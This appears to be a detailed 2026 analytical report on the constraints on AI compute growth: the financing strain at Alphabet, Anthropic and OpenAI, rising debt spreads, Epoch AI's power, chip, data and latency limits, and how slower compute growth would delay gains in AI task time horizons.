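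Google's parent company, Alphabet, had this shortfall in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026):

$42.3 billion of operating cash flow − $51.4 billion of capex = −$9.1 billion

CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that the previous quarter's cash shortfall was Alphabet's first in 22 years as a public company. The third-quarter shortfall looks worse than it is because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, far more than it needed to cover the shortfall, and still had $265 billion in cash and securities. With a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter, that would last about seven years.

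However, Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than the $195 billion to $205 billion it expects to spend in 2026. One investor told Reuters that capital spending of $300 billion could scare investors. If Alphabet spent that much and its operating cash flow stayed at the third-quarter rate, its capital spending would exceed its cash flow by about $130 billion a year, and its reserves would last two years.

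Borrowing has grown quickly across the industry. Companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt during 2026, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis from that December. The large cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, over 2.5 times as much as in all of 2025. AI companies, including Google, Meta and Oracle, have also sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026, according to a count by The Information that Understanding AI cites. Microsoft can still pay for its capital spending from its cash flow.

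### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, so outsiders know much more about Anthropic's finances than about OpenAI's. Some of the figures come from earlier drafts of the prospectus that reporters saw, including the 2025 figures in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

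According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 figures come from leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is less certain, because the figure in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. The details of OpenAI's latest funding round, in NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, also come from unnamed people, whom Bloomberg quoted.

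| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion (draft prospectus) | $13.1 billion (leaked accounts) |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.1 billion (draft prospectus) | $20.9 billion (leaked accounts) |
| Latest revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (company figures) | $50 billion a year as of October 2026 (one unnamed source) |
| Spending on compute | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | $50 billion planned for 2026 (testimony by its president) |
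| Latest fundraising | $81 billion share offering and $26 billion private placement (company announcements) | $11 billion, possibly rising to $20 billion (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Together with revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, this implies growth of about 140% from the first quarter to the second. Growth had slowed sharply, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year.

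Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which costs are counted. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. About $72 billion of that loss came from non-cash accounting charges on instruments such as convertible notes. The remaining loss is nearly $9 billion, so the adjusted figure must exclude other costs too.

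Sources also disagree about its spending on compute. Israel National News gives about $5 billion for the third quarter, half of Epoch AI's estimate. The lower figure seems unlikely for a company short of chips, because it would mean that compute spending barely rose above the first-half average of $4.5 billion a quarter while revenue grew by half.

Anthropic has over $600 billion in future cloud and computing commitments, according to the draft prospectus that Asianet Newsable describes. It cannot cancel about $450 billion of these, so it would owe that money even if its revenue fell. The non-cancellable commitments run for seven to ten years and average $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If revenue held at its third-quarter rate, it would total $68 billion a year, enough to cover these payments but only $4 billion above the upper end of that range.

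Those contracts don't fund fourfold annual growth for long, either. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Another year of such growth would bring it to about $160 billion, well above the average annual spending it has committed to. At that $160 billion rate, the $107 billion raised by the share offering and private placement would last about eight months.

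OpenAI depends even more on investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $50 billion only in October, its revenue for the whole of 2026 will probably be too low to cover even its compute.

The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 would cover nearly six years of operating losses at the 2025 rate. If losses tripled along with compute spending, it would last about two years.

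### The cost of fourfold growth

Spending does not have to grow as fast as compute, because chips get better. Price-performance is the amount of computing power a dollar of chips buys, and the relation is:

**growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance**

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, spending must grow about 3.1-fold each year (4 ÷ 1.3) for compute to grow fourfold. If price-performance improved by 50% a year, spending would still have to grow about 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.5).

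Epoch AI starts from AI capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This is cautious, since Understanding AI reports that analysts expect the five large firms alone to spend more than that. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output (0.9% in the table).

| Year | Spending if chips improve 50% a year | Spending if chips improve 30% a year | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.9% |
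| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 2.4–2.8% |
| 2029 | $7.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | 6–9% |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $29 trillion | 17–26% |

Spending in 2029 would equal 21–28% of present US GDP. By 2030 it would approach what the world now invests in everything from houses to railways, roughly a quarter of world output.

Buyers would have to earn this money back. If the equipment lasts five years, the spending of 2027 to 2029 would cost $2.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion a year, or about 2% of present world output, before electricity, staff and interest. For customers to pay this out of the extra output from AI, AI would have to raise world output by about 2%, which is less than the world economy usually grows in a year. Spending could therefore conceivably stay on trend until 2029 and still pay for itself.

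By the same calculation, the required gain in world output rises to 5–8% by 2030 and 14–24% by 2031. AI would have to add 9 to 16 percentage points to economic growth in 2031 alone, when the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year. Output would not need to rise as much if customers paid for AI partly by spending less on other things, such as wages. But AI spending in 2031 would equal roughly half to four-fifths of current world output, and no saving on wages could free that much labour and material. Epoch AI likewise concludes that fourfold growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

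Slower growth in computing power would cost much less. If spending grew 70% a year, as the large cloud companies' capex did in 2025, purchases of computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). They would grow 2.8-fold at the 118% spending growth of the third quarter of 2026. Chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than that 2.8-fold rate. The difference may mean that some of the extra money went to scarce memory and other parts, though capex also includes buildings and the two figures cover different periods.

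OpenAI and Anthropic could still outgrow the industry for a few years, but only by outbidding other users for chips.

### The case for a funding stop

The International AI Safety Report 2026 raises the possibility of diminishing economic returns, where larger models keep improving but stop being worth what they cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costing $1 billion to develop earns $10 billion in revenue, one costing $10 billion earns $25 billion, and one costing $100 billion earns $40 billion. The middle model earns $15 billion more than the smallest for an extra $9 billion in cost. The largest earns another $15 billion, but for an extra $90 billion. Investors would pay for the middle model but not the largest, even though the largest is the best and earns the most revenue.

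Adoption already shows signs of slowing. Understanding AI cites data from Ramp, a payments company, on 85,000 of its business customers. The share that pays for Anthropic's services reached 45% but has barely grown since July 2026, and OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but only about 8.5% of them pay for a subscription. If few new customers sign up, revenue growth will have to come from existing customers spending more or from free users bringing in more advertising revenue.

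Debt makes slow revenue growth more dangerous. A company that pays for chips from its profits can wait several years for a return, whereas a borrower has to pay interest from the start. Investors judge the risk of a bond by its spread, the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark, which they measure in hundredths of a percentage point, or basis points. CNA reports how much spreads rose in the three months to December 2026:

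| Borrower | Median rise in spread |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 557 basis points |

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would have to pay about 17.5% a year on new unsecured bonds. Suppose it borrowed $10 billion for chips and repaid the loan in equal instalments over five years. At 7% interest it would pay about $2.4 billion a year, and at 17.5% about $3.2 billion. The same chips would cost it 30% more, so it would have to charge customers more or accept a loss.

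A delay in one input can also raise borrowing costs. S&P Global downgraded the bonds of another data-centre company, Edged Compute, after delays to power lines pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. The company has to pay interest on the building before it can collect rent.

The lenders' risks are linked because many loans depend on the same few tenants. Schmedders (2026) warns in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that losses could therefore spread beyond technology companies. Anthropic, for example, has promised $86 billion to smaller cloud firms such as Nscale and Lambda for Nvidia chips. If Anthropic could not pay, these firms might default on their own debts.

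Falling share prices make it harder to replace debt with money from shareholders. By 25 November, Alphabet's shares were about 35% below their mid-year level and an index of chipmakers had fallen more than 43% from its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A company whose share price halves has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve also raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, which gave investors a better return on safer bonds.

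Fear of regulation after the November congressional elections explains only part of the fall, because investors already had doubts about the returns on AI before the vote. Technology shares had been falling since early October, and BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) describes bond buyers as already wary of AI companies in September.

### The case that revenue will catch up

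An investment boom becomes a bubble when prices depend on earnings that never come. So far, AI revenue has grown faster than investment. Understanding AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that AI industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Capital spending at the five large firms grew 2.2-fold over a similar period, to an annual rate of $920 billion.

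Revenue was therefore only about 37% of capex. But if both kept growing at these rates, the ratio would nearly double every year:

| Months after October 2026 | Annual revenue | Annual capex | Revenue as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 37% |
| 12 | $1.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 72% |
| 24 | $6.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion | 139% |

Revenue would overtake capex in about a year and a half. The investment could pay off even if it didn't, because chips and buildings last for several years. But revenue must also cover staff and electricity, and the estimate may count some money twice if it includes both what customers pay Anthropic and what Anthropic pays Google for computing. If revenue only doubled every year while capex kept growing at its current rate, revenue would never catch up.

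Anthropic's revenue can grow even with few new customers. Customers who paid for its services in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, according to its filing. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew eightfold in nine months. Exponential View calculates that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow only about 2% a month, or a little under 27% a year, until 2030 to cover its costs. At the latest quarterly rate, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

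These figures are better evidence of demand than share prices, because customers paid the money. But much of the growth came from one new kind of product, AI agents that write software. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic may need several more products as successful as Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep growing at this pace. Tenfold annual growth in spending per customer also cannot last many years, since a customer that spends $100,000 now would be spending $100 million in three years.

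Cloud companies are earning money from the boom too. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK. CNA reports that Google Cloud has $561 billion in unfulfilled orders, which suggests that customers want the capacity Google is building.

But some of this demand comes from companies that the sellers finance. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement, and Anthropic has promised far larger sums for computing in return. It owes Google $111 billion under cloud contracts, which would be about a fifth of Google Cloud's outstanding orders if all of it counts towards them. Such deals are less worrying as long as Anthropic's customers pay enough to cover them. If those customers cut their spending, Google would lose an important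 source of revenue, and its shares in Anthropic would lose some of their value.

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, believes that too little supply is a greater danger than a bubble. The shortages of 2026 support her view for now, because companies can rent out almost all the capacity they build. They are weaker evidence about 2029, when the capacity companies are now planning will compete for customers. Shortages can even encourage overbuilding, since several companies may build to meet the same unmet demand.

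I see no contradiction between strong demand for AI and large losses for some of the people who financed it.

 A cloud firm that borrowed at 17.5% could go bankrupt while its chips stayed fully rented.

### How a funding limit differs from a physical one

Money can become scarce within weeks, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers builds up over years and buyers can see it in delivery times. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by early November it had closed on only $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. In between, AI shares had fallen for a month. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

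A funding limit can also reverse just as quickly, faster than factories or power lines could become available and disappear again. Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation* reports that shares in the chipmaker AMD rose 11% the day after that fall. In early October, prospective investors had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, and after the fall they discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. Two weeks later Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest offering in history. Within another week the shares were trading 11% below the offer price.

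A funding stop would affect computing power more slowly than share prices. Companies have already ordered chips and signed contracts that they cannot cancel, so new data centres would keep opening for some time after investors lost interest. Chips already running would also remain useful. If a cloud firm went bankrupt, its creditors would want to rent out or sell the hardware, and a developer with cash might get it cheaply. A funding stop could therefore slow the industry's growth while helping one or two developers expand.

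The richest firms would probably be the last to run out of money. Google and Meta can train models with their advertising profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise money from investors or cut their spending. Investors demanded only slightly more interest than before from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but much more from CoreWeave. Even so, the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default reached a record in November, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

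Weaker borrowers may still be able to borrow if they offer more collateral. CNA reports that CoreWeave plans to avoid further unsecured borrowing at current rates through 2027. Its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, should cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the spending it is meant to finance. Such loans depend on the chips' resale value, so they would become harder to get if a wave of bankruptcies flooded the market with used hardware.

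## Which limit is likely to bind first?

Developers count data in tokens, chips in units, electricity in gigawatts and investment in dollars, so it is hard to tell which will run short first. In 2024 Epoch AI put several of these limits on one scale by estimating the largest training run each would allow in 2030.

### Four limits on one scale

If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, data or latency would prevent this. Latency is the time chips spend waiting for one another during training, which adding more chips does not eliminate.

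The power estimate shows how the conversion works. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which about 60 would go to ordinary computing and 30 to AI. Epoch AI assumed that one company could hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to a single run:

30 gigawatts × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 gigawatts

It also projected that by 2030 a watt would do about eight times as much computing as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, partly because chips would improve and partly because developers would switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Eight gigawatts would then match about 38 million of today's H100s running at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, that capacity would complete about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months.

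Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be faster than the last. Its central estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The data estimate covers text, images and video. When models are trained on 20 tokens per weight, compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a fiftyfold uncertainty about the amount of usable data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the compute of the largest training run that data could support.

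| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run in FLOP (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

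Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's run, which was about 10,000 times as large as GPT-2's. It found that power was the limit most likely to bind first, followed by chips.

Whether power or chips will bind first is much less certain than the headline estimates suggest, because their ranges overlap almost completely. Epoch AI also counted only the growth in power that utilities and analysts already expected. It thought a determined buyer could expand the power supply more easily than chip production, which depends on a few specialised companies.

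### The latency wall

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. After the last layer, the training software works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. It then updates the weights and starts on the next batch of text. Adding chips speeds up the work within a layer, but the layers and batches still have to run in sequence.

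Each layer requires four large multiplications on the way forward, and Epoch AI counts another four on the way back. One multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds (millionths of a second): 4.5 for the calculation itself and 9.2 for the chips in a server to exchange their results. Eight of them take about 110 microseconds. The shortest possible training time is then:

**training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches**

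Larger models have more layers. They also need more text, and therefore more batches, so the waiting time grows faster than the model. Take a model with 700 trillion weights. By Epoch AI's formulas it would have about 900 layers and train on 14,000 trillion tokens. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that makes about 233 million batches. If each layer takes 120 microseconds, the time is:

0.00012 seconds × 900 × 233 million ≈ 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months

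This run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A developer that wanted to finish within nine months could not train a much larger model this way, even with unlimited chips.

Bigger batches would reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point, which researchers call the critical batch size. Each update is based on the average of the changes calculated from each example in the batch. Once a batch is large enough to make that average accurate, adding examples barely improves it, and the developer needs nearly as many updates as before.

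Very large clusters also have longer delays, because signals take longer to travel between servers than within one. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates a delay of about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the largest possible nine-month training run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Developers could raise this limit by connecting servers more directly, putting more chips in each server or using fewer layers. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from some trained models with little loss of performance, but it is unclear whether developers could train models without them from the start. The critical batch size may also grow with the model, which would allow runs about ten times larger.

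If runs reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would enter Epoch AI's estimated range for the latency wall in about 2032 and exceed it by 2035. Shorter runs would hit the wall sooner. In the example above, a developer that allowed two months instead of nine could complete only about a tenth as much training. Reinforcement learning adds a delay that these estimates leave out, because a model generates its attempts one token at a time and cannot be trained on them until they are complete.

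A milder problem may appear first. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips may spend more time moving data than calculating. Developers would then gradually get less training out of each chip.

### What has changed since 2024

Data centres have grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Kandek (2026) reports in *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* that Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to an existing 75. That would bring the total to 95, above the 90 gigawatts Epoch AI assumed for 2030. Patel's figure may be too high, since Bloomberg counted only 12 gigawatts due in 2026, a third of it under construction. But even if only that third were added, the total would reach 79 gigawatts, and 15% growth would take it past 90 in 2027.

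The 30 gigawatts assumed for AI also look too low. The United States may have had half that amount by the end of 2025, and the power needs of AI data centres have been doubling every year.

On the other hand, no frontier developer seems to have a third of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 11–14% of the chips in use. Suppose that US data centres have 60 gigawatts for AI in 2030, twice the original assumption, but that one developer has only 12% of it:

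60 gigawatts × 0.12 × 0.8 ≈ 6 gigawatts

A six-month run would still reach nearly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because the two corrections roughly cancel out. However, Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* suggests that frontier runs have settled at around two months, which would allow only 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than a third of the headline figure, but fourfold annual growth would close the gap in less than a year. The 80% share for one run is also generous, as OpenAI used only about half of its compute for all its research and training in 2025.

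Chip production has stayed within the range Epoch AI expected. Its assumptions about the number and speed of new chips imply that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold, and it has grown about 2.5-fold. If that growth continued, the world would have roughly 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A developer with 12% of them could devote 80% of its share, or about 83 million, to one training run, which is close to the original estimate of 100 million.

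By these figures, power would still limit the largest run before chips did. But chip sales can keep growing 2.5-fold only if spending on them almost doubles every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $3.7 trillion in 2029. If investors would not pay for that, chip production would grow more slowly, and the available power would be enough for longer.

Power has also become harder to add quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI expected a new electrical transformer to take up to two years. In *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*, gregkahn puts the wait for large high-voltage orders at three to four years, and Horton's figure is five years or more.

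Patel expects chips to be the harder limit. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on the interview that Kandek describes (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*), the main bottleneck was packaging in 2023, then power and data centres in 2024 and 2025. Since 2026 it has been logic and memory. Patel expects the main bottleneck between 2028 and 2030 to be the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML makes about 70 of these a year and may reach 100 by 2030.

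His main reason, LongPort reports, is that chips have a longer supply chain than power or data centres. This is plausible for a developer that can run gas turbines or find spare grid capacity, because there is no comparable way round a memory shortage. It is less convincing for a site that needs a new high-voltage connection, which can take as long to build as a new chip factory.

### Investors and regulators

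Epoch AI left money out of its 2024 comparison, but *AI in 2030* treats investment as a key uncertainty. The report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that growth in compute, data, hardware and energy use could continue until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing, on clusters costing around $200 billion, about as much as Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026.

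The report gives three reasons as the most credible for growth to depart from this trend. Society might coordinate AI development differently, for example through tight regulation or a change in investor sentiment. Chips or energy might run short. Or AI might automate much of AI research, which could speed up progress.

Regulation therefore appears alongside the hard limits as something that could slow growth before 2030. Genewein and colleagues also list deliberate slowdown as a bottleneck, although they think competition between companies and countries might override it. Neither work estimates how likely a strict law is or when one might pass, so they give reason to take governance seriously as a possible first limit but little evidence on whether it would be.

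The case for continued investment is more detailed. *AI in 2030* points out that companies had already planned larger clusters up to 2028, and that AI developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year. Industry revenue has since grown faster, at 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026. But lenders now provide a larger share of the funding, and they may be less patient.

### Slower growth without a wall

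Growth could slow even if nothing ran out. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times starts from investors' uncertainty about how much a much larger AI system would earn. The hardware for one expansion of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. If the models disappointed customers, investors would lose most of that money.

Investors are therefore more likely to pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and see what the new models earn before paying for the next one. But each increase takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Building a new data centre takes one to two years. When spending reaches around $300 billion, the developer may need chips from a new factory, which takes four to five years to build.

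If each tenfold increase in compute takes longer than the last, a developer's annual growth slows even when it has enough chips, power and money and finishes every project on time. Suppose a developer builds up from one unit of compute to ten in one year, then to 100 over the next two. Its annual growth falls from tenfold to about 3.2-fold (the square root of ten). If the next tenfold increase took three years, growth would fall to about 2.2-fold a year.

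The argument depends on investors waiting for results. If the developer in the example started both projects at once, it would have 100 units after two years, and its compute would still have grown tenfold a year. Companies did commit further ahead in 2026. Anthropic signed non-cancellable contracts worth about $450 billion, and SK hynix sold memory under five-year agreements. Such commitments keep growth fast but increase the losses if demand is weak.

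The size of the effect is uncertain too. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute, but elsewhere in the same analysis it gives eight months, and it thinks four months is possible. Epoch expected a slowdown soon, yet OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. OpenAI could do this partly because it rents chips that cloud companies had already ordered. That will become harder once developers use most of the world's AI chips. Even then, the largest training run could keep growing for a while because, according to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it lasts.

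### How one shortage leads to another

A developer that lacks a grid connection can often pay to generate its own power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware. By 2030 this could rise to 40%, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power as in 2024, and each unit of computing power would need a quarter of the electricity. Each dollar spent on chips would therefore require twice as much electricity.

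Scarce memory also makes computing equipment more expensive. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, about 30% of large technology companies' capital expenditure now goes to memory. If the price of memory doubled, the same equipment would cost 30% more, and a company with a fixed budget could buy 23% less of it. The company would appear to be limited by money, but the underlying cause would be a shortage of memory factories.

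A lack of data would increase the demand for chips. Epoch AI estimates that generating enough good synthetic text for a larger model would take about as much compute as training the model on it. A developer that ran out of human text would then need roughly twice as much compute for the same training run.

One shortage can also ease another. If memory makers deliver fewer chips, data centres need less electricity, and developers need less money to equip them. Whichever limit binds first will therefore probably delay the others.

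Money looks most likely to cause the first marked slowdown, because it could become scarce within weeks and because fourfold growth would require roughly $3 trillion in 2028. Chips and electricity could follow very soon afterwards. Their earliest dates in the table below are at most about six months apart, and each is uncertain by more than that, so the order could easily change.

| Limit | How it binds in late 2026 | Earliest date it could cut growth below trend | Time needed to relieve it |
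|---|---|---|---|
| Money | expensive loans for weaker borrowers; leading developers can still raise large sums | 2027, if investors pull back | weeks if markets recover; years if AI revenue has to catch up |
| Data | good tasks may be scarce in some subjects; no sign of a general shortage | 2027, if the low estimate of public text is right and substitutes work badly | probably months for new tasks and synthetic data, if chips are available |
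| Chips | memory is nearly sold out and AI companies ration their services | around the end of 2027, if the five leading developers have taken over most other users' chips | about 2 years to upgrade a factory; 4–5 years to build one |
| Electricity | delays at some sites and higher costs | first half of 2028, if developers can use only half of the grid's spare capacity | almost none where a connected site can cut its use at peak hours; 5 years or more for large transformers and many turbines |
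| Latency | does not yet limit the size of runs | about 2032 | unknown; requires new networks or training methods |

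## How much would AI progress slow if compute growth slowed?

A shortage of chips, power or money slows AI progress only to the extent that better models need more compute. Developers also improve their methods, so the same capability takes less compute. If they could keep doing that with a fixed stock of chips, a hard limit on compute might hardly slow progress.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

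### From compute to time horizon

The model measures capability by time horizon, and assumes that this depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A lets a developer train the same model with half the compute. F can be any smooth function at this stage.

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute:

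**yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out the number of researchers, which amounts to assuming that compute, not people, limits research.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency soon does too, at λ ÷ β times that rate. If training compute grows in step with experimental compute, the two equations combine into one:

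**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute**

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

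Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. The multiplier is then 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.9, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

These are logarithmic growth rates. Halving fourfold annual growth therefore means twofold growth, because compute that doubles every year takes two years to quadruple.

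### A test on two model families

The model predicts that each tenfold increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same factor when developers train small and large models with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

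They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. This slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little text for the largest. After they corrected for this, the slope explained 95%. It implies that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

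The fit is good, but it covers only two families from 2024, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning. It also tests only the link between training compute and capability. It cannot show whether experiments or researchers drive algorithmic progress, because models within each family use the same algorithms.

Some curvature remained after the correction, which may mean that γ falls as models grow. If so, slower compute growth would delay the date when models succeed at week-long tasks half the time by seven years instead of two.

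### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the past trend continued, and would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend. Higher reliability takes longer to achieve, so more of the progress towards it would come after compute growth slows.

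OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so these dates are illustrations rather than current forecasts. If the extra money postpones the slowdown, the delays will be shorter.

The old trend is out of date too. It has the time horizon doubling every seven months, whereas Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in 2026. Suppose a model can complete 16-hour tasks and the next milestone is a working month, or 167 hours:

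log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, this takes about 14 months. If growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the milestone takes 27. The same calculation works for other rates of compute growth:

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (past trend) | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth of chip sales) | 6 months | 20 months |
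| 2-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.4-fold (more efficient chips, no new electricity) | 16 months | 56 months |

If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

The four-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with the model. Under the model, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold to about elevenfold a year (4^(7÷4) ≈ 11). OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown far more slowly than that. Either the measurements exaggerate recent gains, or something besides the quantity of compute has sped up. Better training methods and AI's own help with research are the obvious candidates, and neither would necessarily slow down if compute growth did.

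### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the part of the capability gain that compute growth does not explain. Any error in measuring capability or compute therefore ends up in the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of research from 2024, found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, which is the standard figure. It also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress over the previous decade than better algorithms had.

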